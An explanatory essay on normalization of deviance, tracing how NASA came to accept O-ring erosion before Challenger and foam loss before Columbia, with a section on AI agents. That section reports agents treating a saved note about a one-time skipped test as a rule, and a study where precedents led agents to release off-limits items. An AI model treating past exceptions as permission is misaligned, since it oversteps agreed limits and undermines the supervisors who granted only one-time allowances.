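# Normalization of deviance: how repeated exceptions become the rule in organizations and AI agents

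## What normalization of deviance means

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to accept a repeated departure from its own standard as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died. Safety researchers have since applied the idea to oil rigs, operating rooms, railways and, recently, companies that build AI.

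The process starts when something departs from a standard, such as a written procedure or a specification of how a machine should behave. People look into the departure, find a reason to go ahead, and no harm follows. The next time, they compare what they see with the case they accepted before rather than with the original standard. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes how this let NASA's engineers and managers "carry on as if nothing were wrong" while the shuttle's booster rockets kept coming back damaged. Each time, they first treated the damage as a raised risk and then, after analysis, reclassified it as normal. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, add that further departures start from the new normal, and that usually only a bad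 outcome or someone from outside breaks the cycle. Outsiders are better placed to do so because, according to a definition of Vaughan's cited in the security writer Bruce Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, they still see the behavior as deviant when people inside the organization no longer do.

The word "deviance" is a little misleading because it suggests rule-breaking. Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers broke no rules in the launch decisions she studied and followed the agency's procedures for accepting risk exactly. The hardware departed from the standard, because it was not behaving as its designers had intended. So a group can normalize a departure while doing all its paperwork correctly, and the paperwork may even reassure it.

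### A limit that moves

How far exceptions can go depends on what reviewers compare each case against. Suppose the limit is 10 units and reviewers allow a 10% margin. Under a fixed standard, which is set in advance and stays the same even if earlier cases exceeded it safely, they never accept anything above 11. Under a moving baseline, each accepted value becomes the new limit, and the next case may exceed it by another 10%. After *n* exceptions that each use the full margin, the accepted value is 10 × 1.1ⁿ.

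| Exception | Accepted value | Increase over the last accepted case | Excess over the original limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 1.0 (10%) | 10% |
| 2 | 12.1 | 1.1 (10%) | 21% |
| 5 | 16.1 | 1.5 (10%) | 61% |
| 8 | 21.4 | 1.9 (10%) | 114% |
| 10 | 25.9 | 2.4 (10%) | 159% |

No reviewer approves more than a 10% increase, yet the tenth approval raises the limit to more than two and a half times the original. Each increase also adds more than the last. The tenth still looks like 10%, but it adds 2.4 units, more than twice the margin the reviewers started with.

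A moving baseline only gives permission, though. Something else has to push the values up, whether that is a tighter schedule, a wearing part or a more ambitious plan. And a baseline tied strictly to the last case would come down again after a mild one. In practice groups seem to keep the largest case they have survived as their reference. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, compares NASA's record of tolerated damage to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger and larger departures. (Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so it counts as her own view restated and not as a second opinion.)

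People seldom loosen a standard by a neat percentage and more often change what its words mean. The physicist Richard Feynman described an example involving the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on Challenger. The original rule seems to have required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice as long as the time NASA wanted to certify. NASA kept replacing parts, so the rule came to apply to components instead of whole engines. Then inspectors found cracked blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The Federal Aviation Administration, which used the same doubling rule for aircraft engines, counts a crack as a failure. In the spirit of that rule, the permitted time should have dropped to half of 1,375 seconds, but NASA set it at the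 full 1,375. NASA officials eventually defended the system by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

### Calculation, error and learning

The usual, simpler explanation of organizational wrongdoing is that managers know the rule and break it when they expect the gain to outweigh the penalty. Vaughan calls such managers "amoral calculators", a term from the legal scholars Robert Kagan and John Scholz. She expected to confirm this explanation. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind", but that she changed her mind after reading NASA's own documents.

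Some people do calculate. Vaughan cites the Ford executives who weighed the cost of redesigning the Pinto, a car with a known defect, against a money value for the lives the defect would take. But she also cites Peter Grabosky's review of seventeen cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Some cases don't fit neatly into either account. Executives who fixed prices in the heavy electrical equipment industry knew that they were acting illegally, but still thought of themselves as following the customs of their trade. The distinction therefore depends on whether people saw the act as a wrong worth risking or as the ordinary way to do the job, and not simply on whether they knew the rule. This matters in practice because someone who is calculating will take a larger fine into account, but it means little to people who believe that they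 are complying.

Normalization of deviance requires a series of decisions in which accepting earlier exceptions changes how people judge later ones. A tired nurse who skips a check once and harms a patient has made an error, but that error may not be part of any such series. Vaughan calls the Challenger launch "one decision in a stream of decisions", and most of her explanation concerns the years before it.

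Learning is hard to tell apart from normalization of deviance. Engineers set their first limits with little data and often guess low. If tests show that a part holds at 30 units, raising its limit from 10 to 15 is sensible, and refusing to raise it wastes money for no gain in safety. But an outsider looking at the rulebook can't tell whether a limit was loosened because of test results or because people got used to exceeding it.

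Feynman's account of the engines includes both real improvements and a new definition of failure. He counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half and three in the second. The number fell because engineers had built special rigs, found causes and corrected them. They eventually gave the cracking blades a new shape, a treated surface and a coating against heat, and the blades had not cracked since. Unlike these fixes, the new definition of failure changed neither the engines nor what people knew about them. Even so, Feynman granted that NASA might be right to treat cracks as a maintenance problem, since inspectors could catch them before a blade broke. He objected that nobody knew whether cracks always grew slowly enough for that. Vaughan found the same gap in the booster group, whose members understood that the boosters were working but not why they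 worked as they did. A sound revision rests on some understanding of the cause, which past success alone doesn't provide.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) propose a way for outsiders to distinguish learning from normalization. They suggest checking whether, across many revisions, changes follow new safety information, which suggests learning, or competitors' moves, which suggests normalization. They call this only a partial test. It will be weakest when a rival's release and new safety findings arrive in the same month, which is probably common in a fast-moving industry.

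### Conditions that help it along

Barkett and colleagues draw four conditions that support normalization of deviance from earlier research on organizational failure. The first is production pressure from schedule, cost or competition, which makes safety checks look like delays and leaves the burden of proof with whoever wants to stop. The second is false assurance from past success, which leads people to treat each exception that caused no harm as a reason to accept the next. The third is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way division of labor and reporting lines keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. The fourth is weak independent oversight, which leaves a group to judge its own exceptions, often because the regulator has grown close to the people it regulates.

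Barkett and colleagues call the inference from past success logically invalid, which is slightly too strong, because a run of safe flights is some evidence of safety, though weak. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The shuttles had flown 24 missions before Challenger's last. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, if the engineers were right, and almost 100% if the managers were. The safe flights therefore favored the managers' figure by a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1, although the two figures differed by a factor of a thousand.

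Finding these conditions in an organization does not show that the process is under way there, because nearly every company works under production pressure. Barkett and colleagues cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues, which covers 33 papers from industries such as oil and gas, healthcare and rail, as a sign that the dynamics belong to any organization managing risk under competition. The review cannot support that claim, because Sedlar and colleagues found their papers by searching for "normalization of deviance" and closely related terms, and most of the literature is conceptual. It shows that researchers in many industries find the idea useful, but not how often the process occurs or how often a group relaxes a rule and comes to no harm. Barkett and colleagues are careful in their claims about AI companies, writing that "consistency is not proof".

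### Agents, context and memory

Vaughan's account is about people who talk, remember and reassure each other. Something similar could in principle happen in software that keeps a record of its own actions.

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training, and its context, the text it is currently processing. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files or sending messages, over many steps. After each step, the surrounding software adds the action and its result to the context, which the model uses to choose its next action. Late in a long task, much of the context may be the model's own earlier work.

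The model's weights stay the same throughout, but it can choose differently when its context includes an earlier exception. A past action can therefore become a precedent, an earlier decision that makes a similar later one more likely, whether or not the earlier one was correct. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of this in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, where one correct release of an item made agents more likely to release a similar item that was still off limits.

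Persistent memory consists of the notes or records that an agent keeps from one task or session and reads in later ones, whereas context normally ends with the session. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes persistent memory as a standard component of agents in commercial use, including coding assistants that reuse what they know of a program and personal assistants that remember their users. For example, in an experiment in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), several agents work through the same emails in the same order, and all but one can look up past interactions.

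A supervisor might let an agent skip a slow test once to meet a deadline. The agent saves a note: "Skipped the slow test, release went fine." A month later, a new session retrieves the note, which leaves out that a supervisor allowed the skip and that it was for one time only. Because nothing else on file covers that test, the note now serves as the rule. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls stored material of this kind "silently authoritative".

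It is less clear whether this should be called normalization of deviance, as it was at NASA. The booster group argued about evidence and together came to believe that the risk was acceptable. But an agent may just be repeating a pattern in its context, and it may do so as readily after a correct decision as after a wrong one.

### Four tests for a case

Normalization of deviance requires a fixed standard, set in advance. Without one, there is nothing to depart from, and a group that accepts surprising results may just be learning what its equipment does. New technologies often lack such a standard. Barkett and colleagues point out that where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline.

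Did accepting one departure raise the chance of accepting the next? In symbols, the claim is that

P(accept the next | accepted the last) > P(accept the next | refused the last),

with the people, the evidence and the pressure held equal. Experimenters can check this for an AI agent by running it twice with histories that differ in a single item. Nobody can rerun NASA in 1985. For historical cases the best substitute is a document in which someone gives an earlier acceptance as the reason for a new one, and Feynman found that argument often in NASA's flight reviews. Even then, people sometimes cite a precedent for a decision they have already made on other grounds.

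Which explanation fits depends partly on who knew about the departure from the rule. The calculator account fits better if people understood that they were breaking a rule and concealed it. If the information never reached the decision-makers, ignorance or structural secrecy explains more. Normalization in the full sense requires people who saw the departure and judged it acceptable, frequently in writing and in front of their superiors.

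A record of repeated acceptances can have causes other than normalization of deviance. Under steady production pressure, an organization can accept ten exceptions in a row without any one influencing the next, because each would have been accepted anyway. If the organization is learning, its limits should loosen after new tests and sometimes tighten. If ignorance was the cause, the acceptances should stop once people have the facts. If people are simply copying earlier decisions, correct exceptions should spread about as easily as mistaken ones.

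## The Challenger O-rings, 1977 to 1986

NASA's reviewers wrote down why they approved each shuttle flight, so the Challenger case suits these tests unusually well. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, published much of this paperwork in 1986. It traced the accident to a leak in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket. Engineers had been arguing about that type of joint since 1977.

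### The joint and its seals

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted each shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built them, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Each booster reached the launch site as four loaded steel segments, which workers stacked. At each of the three joints between segments, called field joints, a steel tongue on the upper segment slid into a U-shaped slot on the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster and blocked the gap between tongue and slot. The primary O-ring had to hold in the burning gas, and the secondary was its backup. A layer of putty was meant to keep the heat off both rings.

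According to the Rogers Commission, the seal relied on the rocket's own pressure. At ignition the gas pushed on the putty, the putty squeezed the air behind it, and the air forced the primary O-ring into the gap. This had to happen quickly, because the same pressure bent the steel parts away from each other and widened the gap, an effect engineers called joint rotation. The gap was fully open after about six tenths of a second, and an O-ring that hadn't sealed by then might never seal. Cold made sealing harder because it stiffened the rubber, which then sprang back slowly.

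Inspectors found two problems when they took recovered boosters apart. In erosion, hot gas burned away some of the rubber, typically because a jet of gas had come through a hole in the putty. In blow-by, gas got past an O-ring before it sealed and left soot on the far side. Blow-by was more serious, because an O-ring loses rubber much faster while gas is still flowing around it. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, so the original standard allowed no damage.

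Vaughan's book describes what followed as a five-step cycle. A signal of danger appears, NASA officially acknowledges it, engineers review the evidence, NASA officially accepts the risk, and the shuttle flies. Each new cycle starts from the standard set by the previous one.

### A backup that might not work, 1977 to 1983

In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster casing with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The steel held, but the joint opened by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch where Thiokol had calculated it would close. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause serious problems and planned no further tests. Marshall's engineers disagreed sharply. In October one of them, Leon Ray, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed. The first called for a fix "to prevent hot gas leaks and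 resulting catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo. Ray also took the measurements to two O-ring manufacturers, and staff at one told him the gap was larger than any they had experience with.

In 1980 a NASA committee checking whether the shuttle was fit to fly asked for full-scale tests of the joint. The booster program answered that its existing tests, together with larger O-rings and thicker shims (thin metal spacers that tighten the fit), were enough, and the committee approved the motor in September. In November NASA listed the joint as Criticality 1R, which the Rogers Commission defined as meaning that the shuttle could be lost if both the part and its backup failed. But NASA noted in the listing that nobody knew whether the backup would seal if the primary O-ring failed after the motor had passed 40% of its maximum pressure.

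Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981, on the second mission, when it burned 53 thousandths of an inch into a primary O-ring. This was the deepest damage inspectors found in any field joint before the accident. The design had failed by the original standard, but Marshall didn't enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the reviews before the third flight. Thiokol suspected holes in the putty and began testing how workers applied it. The Commission's record for this flight therefore contains the first and last steps of Vaughan's cycle, but no official acknowledgment or acceptance in between.

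New tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the backup. On December 17 they changed the joint's rating from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1, which meant that its failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required such systems to survive one failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, signed it on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two other NASA officials told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

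The case for the waiver relied partly on the Titan III, an Air Force rocket that had flown safely with a single O-ring in a similar joint. The comparison made the shuttle's joint look safer than it was, because the Titan's tightly fitting insulation took most of the pressure, while the shuttle had only putty between the gas and the O-rings.

The new rating also did little to change people's thinking. Glynn Lunney, who then managed the shuttle program, testified that he approved the waiver believing both seals would work except when the parts fitted as badly as their tolerances allowed. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, thought the same. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still used the old 1R rating long afterward.

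### From "acceptable" to "within experience base"

Erosion returned in February 1984 on the tenth flight, 41-B. It reached about 40 thousandths of an inch in one field joint and in one nozzle joint, where the booster meets its exhaust nozzle. This time Thiokol filed a problem report, and all five steps of the cycle followed.

Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 90 thousandths of an inch of an O-ring. In a laboratory test, an O-ring with 95 thousandths cut out of it had held about three times the motor's pressure. The margin was 5 thousandths, or about 5.5%. The phrase "acceptable erosion" first appeared in a Marshall briefing on March 8, 1984, according to *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. At the end of the month, headquarters approved the next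 flight, 41-C, accepting that some erosion might occur. It also ordered a formal review of the joints, but issued the order outside the flight reviews so that launches wouldn't have to wait. Marshall asked to close the review in August 1985, after nine more flights.

The new limit came from measurements, so replacing "no damage" with "less damage than a test O-ring survived" could count as learning. But Thiokol didn't know what determined the strength of the jet of hot gas. Keith Coates, a Marshall engineer, complained at the time that Thiokol hadn't supplied the data to support its confidence in a damaged O-ring, and called its plans for resolving the problem "very weak".

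A safety check caused some of the damage. After closing a joint, technicians pumped air between the two O-rings to check for leaks. Putty could hide a leak, so NASA raised the air pressure from 50 pounds per square inch (psi) to 100 and then to 200. The higher pressure tested the O-ring properly, but it also blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could later reach the rubber. By the Commission's count, nozzle joints had O-ring trouble on 12% of flights when tested at 50 psi, 56% at 100 psi and 88% at 200 psi. Thiokol and NASA knew about this risk but kept the check because they thought an undetected leak was worse. Knowing where the holes came from probably made the erosion look like an understood side effect.

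The twelfth flight, in August 1984, had the first blow-by, a small amount of soot behind a nozzle O-ring. In September Mulloy began to call the erosion "allowable" in his briefings. The next two flights had no damage.

On January 24, 1985, flight 51-C lifted off with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Two field joints had both erosion and blow-by. In one of them, soot covered nearly a third of the joint's circumference, and heat reached a secondary O-ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the joints, described the sooty grease as jet black.

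Mulloy urgently requested a summary of every earlier case, including the reasons for accepting the condition in the nozzle joints. Thiokol replied in February that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, but that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". An 18-page briefing at Marshall covered the temperature, but the single page that reached headquarters on February 21 did not mention cold. It referred the reader to the review before 41-C and called the risk acceptable because the exposure was short and there was a backup seal, although the joint had been officially rated for two years as one that could not count on a backup.

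Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away. At 100°F it stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

### A constraint that didn't constrain

NASA canceled the mission covered by the February review and flew its hardware in April 1985 as flight 51-B. In June inspectors opened the left nozzle joint and found that the primary O-ring had never sealed. It had lost 171 thousandths of an inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum of 90, and the gas had also burned 32 thousandths into the secondary O-ring.

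Mulloy responded by placing a launch constraint on the shuttle. Under Marshall's definition, a constraint holds until engineers solve the problem or have sufficient reason to think it won't occur on the coming flight. Mulloy described it to the Commission as a duty to discuss the problem at each review and check that the latest damage was "within our experience base". He then waived it for six flights in a row. Marshall's explanation was that the 100-pound leak check on that nozzle joint had been too weak to reveal a bad O-ring, and that 200 pounds would fix this. Mulloy had no constraint on the field joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out to him that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joints was suspect too.

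On August 19, Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on the full history of the O-ring problem. They described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The next shuttle took off eight days later. In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in the tracking system, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. Asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy called the closure a clerical error.

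The reasons that reviewers gave over these two years changed in kind:

| Review | Reason for going ahead | Basis of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 1984, for 41-C | At most 90 thousandths of erosion, and a seal that held at 95 | A calculation and a laboratory test |
| February 1985, for 51-E | Short exposure and a backup seal | The 41-C review, cited by name |
| July 1985, for 51-F | A stronger leak check | A new explanation of the failed seal |
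| September 1985, for 51-J | "Within experience base" | Damage on earlier flights |
| November 1985, for 61-B | "Within previously accepted experience" | Earlier acceptances |
| December 1985, for 61-C | "No 61-B flight anomalies" | None, although both nozzle joints had eroded |

The February and November entries are the best evidence for Vaughan's account, because in each the reviewers cited an earlier acceptance to justify a new one. Under oath, Mulloy came close to describing a moving baseline. Commissioner Robert Hotz suggested that NASA had raised its criteria for flight as it experienced more erosion, and had waived the limit when the damage exceeded it. Mulloy asked whether Hotz meant the case in which the primary O-ring had failed to seal, and then agreed.

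No field joint before Challenger's last flight eroded more deeply than the 53 thousandths of an inch recorded in 1981, but reviewers came to accept more kinds of damage there: first erosion of the primary O-ring, then soot behind it, and then heat on the backup. In the nozzle joints, erosion tended to get deeper, with depths of 39, 46, 68 and 171 thousandths between February 1984 and April 1985 and milder cases in between.

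### What 24 safe flights could show

Suppose that each of the 24 flights before Challenger's last carried the same independent chance *p* of a loss. The probability that all of them would come home is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

So the record was still compatible with losing up to about 11.7% of flights, or more than one in nine. This is an upper limit, not a best estimate. The shuttle would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to lower that limit to the 1 in 100,000 that NASA's managers believed in.

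The formula also assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones. Only four of those flights had launched with O-rings at 63°F or colder. If only those four count as evidence about a cold launch, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 53%.

Feynman, who served on the Commission, objected both to the size of the sample and to treating flights that came back with erosion simply as successes. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so erosion was also evidence of a fault. He compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

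He was equally critical of the claim that the O-rings had a "safety factor of three", which rested on erosion having gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a test O-ring fail. He argued that if the expected load cracks a bridge beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was never supposed to crack. The calculation of maximum erosion was also poorly founded, because Thiokol had fitted a curve to scattered data. Some of the points lay at twice the value on the curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising.

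NASA also had a larger record to consult before the launch. Its range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that great care might get the figure below 1 in 100. Each shuttle had two boosters, which doubles the risk. Estimating the risk this way required no knowledge of O-rings.

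### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Engineers at Thiokol were alarmed and joined a telephone conference that evening with NASA managers in Alabama and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the primary O-ring's sealing. If the gas broke through late, the joint might already have opened too far for the secondary O-ring to seal. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

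Thiokol based that limit on precedent, choosing the temperature of flight 51-C because nothing colder had flown. That flight had suffered the worst blow-by of any mission, which made the limit hard to defend on safety grounds. Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing to invent one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. Someone else pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had blow-by. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

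Thiokol's staff left the call to confer for five minutes, but took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back with a recommendation to launch. Drawing on the earlier reviews, its managers now reasoned that the primary O-ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that the secondary would seal if the primary did not.

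During the break, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, also argued to the NASA managers that Thiokol, as he understood it, had qualified the motor only down to 40°F. That would have been a fixed standard, and the launch clearly broke it. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55°F. McDonald found this absurd, because such a mass of fuel would barely cool even after hours in extreme cold.

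The evidence linking cold to O-ring damage was stronger than anyone on the call realized. Participants compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which were spread between 53 and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission included the flights without damage and counted field-joint damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The boosters from one of those twenty sank, so nobody could inspect them. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 8,855, or 0.4%.

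The leak check complicates this comparison, because all four cold flights came after NASA raised the test pressure in field joints to 200 pounds per square inch. But the pattern holds among the 15 flights checked at that pressure. All four cold flights had damage, compared with two of the eleven warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the six damaged ones is about 1.1%.

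In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalyzed the flight data using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with a condition such as temperature. They found strong evidence that cold increased damage. They estimated the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure as at least 13% at 31°F, the launch temperature they used, and about 2% at 60°F. Waiting for 60°F would therefore have removed most of the risk from these joints, but 2% for this one kind of joint was still worse than the working engineers' estimate for the whole shuttle. If the risk was 13%, a launch at 31°F would most likely have succeeded, and the next review could have cited it as the new coldest flight.

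Columbia Magazine's explanation for the engineers' failure that night, a lack of data, is only partly right. Boisjoly told the conference that he couldn't quantify his concern, and there were few measurements of how O-rings behave in the cold. But Thiokol and NASA had the flight history in their own files, and nobody had compared all the flights by temperature.

### Rival explanations

Vaughan says in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that the launch decision "resulted from NASA's institutionalised process of normalising signals of danger". The 1984 and 1985 reviews support her view well, because reviewers discussed the damage in front of their superiors and gave technical reasons for accepting it. Even Boisjoly told the Commission that he had felt comfortable flying under normal circumstances, meaning within the range of existing data.

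The Commission emphasized a flawed decision process. The top officials responsible for the launch, including Jesse Moore at headquarters and Arnold Aldrich, the program manager in Houston, testified that they hadn't known about Thiokol's objections or the launch constraint. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, but failed to inform senior officials or act promptly.

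Ignorance is a good explanation for what Moore and Aldrich did in January 1986, but not for the earlier decisions, because headquarters had accepted erosion in March 1984 and heard the full history in August 1985. The Commission found that the August briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Better reporting might have stopped the last launch, but senior officials already knew about much of the problem and had let flights continue.

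The Commission's evidence does cast doubt on Vaughan's conclusion that managers followed the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the program office in Houston, but the office apparently never learned of this one. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy can explain how a report gets lost between offices, but it explains less well why Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to tell Aldrich about the teleconference even though a deputy had suggested it. Mulloy answered that the issue belonged at Marshall's level and that the launch broke no launch rule. He may have believed this, but the Commission saw a tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems instead of passing them on.

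Boisjoly and McDonald give a simpler account, in which managers under pressure overruled engineers. Their account is hard to improve on for the night of January 27. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favor of launching, and the Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Lund's testimony supports their description of the pressure. Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening Lund felt he had to prove that the motor would fail. No one could prove that, because O-rings had survived every earlier flight.

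But a division between engineers and managers doesn't explain all nine years. The first objections came from NASA's engineers, and Thiokol's engineers resisted them. Hardy, who was appalled by the recommendation to delay, was also an engineering manager. There is also no good evidence that Mulloy or Mason thought they were gambling with the crew's lives. Most evidence of their thinking comes from testimony after the accident, when everyone had a reputation to protect, so the earlier documents deserve more weight. In those documents, Marshall's managers repeat the argument about margins in routine reviews, when no engineer was demanding a delay.

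The documents also show that some people never accepted the damage as normal. In a July 1985 memo to Lund, copied to McDonald and reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly warned that a similar failure in a field joint could cost lives. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, opened an October report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" He had come to think that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint. Asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." By late 1985, normalization describes the official reviews better than the views of everyone who worked on the boosters.

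Organizational researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken offered a different explanation in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988). Repeated success makes people confident that they have safety to spare, so they make small changes to save money or get more out of the system. Each change is a reasonable experiment, but the organization learns where the limit was only when something fails. In both this account and Vaughan's, the group takes success as evidence that it is safe to continue. But fine-tuners deliberately reduce a margin they think is too generous, while Vaughan's engineers explain away signs that the margin is smaller than they thought.

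Parts of the shuttle program look like fine-tuning. NASA introduced a lighter booster casing on the sixth flight and planned to run the main engines at higher power to carry heavier loads. The field joint fits that description less well. NASA raised the leak-check pressure to make the seal safer, and the damage that followed was a side effect. Thiokol kept shipping the old joint, but it probably did not think it had safety to spare, because by August 1985 it had drawn up 43 possible designs for a better one.

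## Columbia and the return of the same pattern, 1981 to 2003

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing, opening a hole in the heat shield. When Columbia returned on February 1, hot air entered the hole and melted the wing from inside, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people aboard. NASA had known for more than twenty years that the tank shed foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's history and culture as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident.

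By the time it lost Columbia in 2003, NASA had spent years correcting the faults that the Rogers Commission found after Challenger, so the accident is a test of how well an organization can guard against a failure it has already suffered. The test is imperfect because NASA made most of those changes before Vaughan named normalization of deviance in 1996.

### From forbidden event to maintenance job

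The foam kept ice from forming on a tank of extremely cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen. It had to stay in place because parts of the heat shield were so delicate that pressing lightly with a thumbnail left a mark. NASA originally specified that "no debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank", apart from material that heating normally wore away. Designers built the heat shield to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-ounce weight falling an inch.

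The first flight, in April 1981, broke this standard when debris damaged the heat shield, and workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterward that they would have struggled to clear Columbia for launch if they had known what the tank would shed. Debris hit the shuttle on every later flight too. Shuttles came home with an average of 143 marks in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

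Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, where the front of the shuttle joined the tank. The Board found that this ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. NASA didn't find two of those seven cases until the Board asked it to search its old images.

When NASA declared an in-flight anomaly, someone had to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Over the years managers asked for less and less before closing a foam anomaly:

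| Flight | Foam loss | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19-by-12-inch piece of the ramp | Closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, without addressing the cause |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Five areas, one reaching into the ramp | Closed it after making small holes to vent trapped gas |
| STS-42, January 1992 | Two areas 8 to 12 inches across | Launched the next flight with the anomaly still open |
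| STS-50, June 1992 | 26-by-10-inch piece from the ramp area | Called it an "accepted flight risk" |
| STS-56 and STS-58, 1993 | Foam from around the tank's midsection | Called it "in-family" |
| STS-87, November 1997 | Many small pieces, with 109 large marks on the shuttle | Tried fixes over nine flights, then accepted the remaining loss |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of the ramp | Declared no anomaly |

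The damage did not get steadily worse. The most severe case came in December 1988, when material from a booster's nose left 298 large marks on the shuttle Atlantis and knocked off a tile. A thick aluminum plate happened to lie under the gap and may have prevented the heat from burning through. Foam loss stayed fairly constant over the shuttle's life, according to the Board, but the standard for paperwork shifted.

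NASA called a problem "in-family" if it was familiar and understood. Its definition also let managers apply the term to performance outside the limits, as long as the same thing had happened before and they approved it. The rules therefore came close to making each approved exception the new baseline. NASA had introduced the category after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. As a result, familiar problems got less, even when they broke a design requirement.

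Managers also failed to distinguish clearly between two other terms. An "accepted risk" was a real threat that NASA chose to tolerate, while "no safety-of-flight issue" meant no threat to the crew or vehicle. After the 1992 ramp loss, one office called the foam an "accepted risk" and another called the same foam "no safety-of-flight issue." Neither term strictly fit, since NASA defined an accepted risk as a threat whose circumstances were unlikely to recur, and foam came off on most flights.

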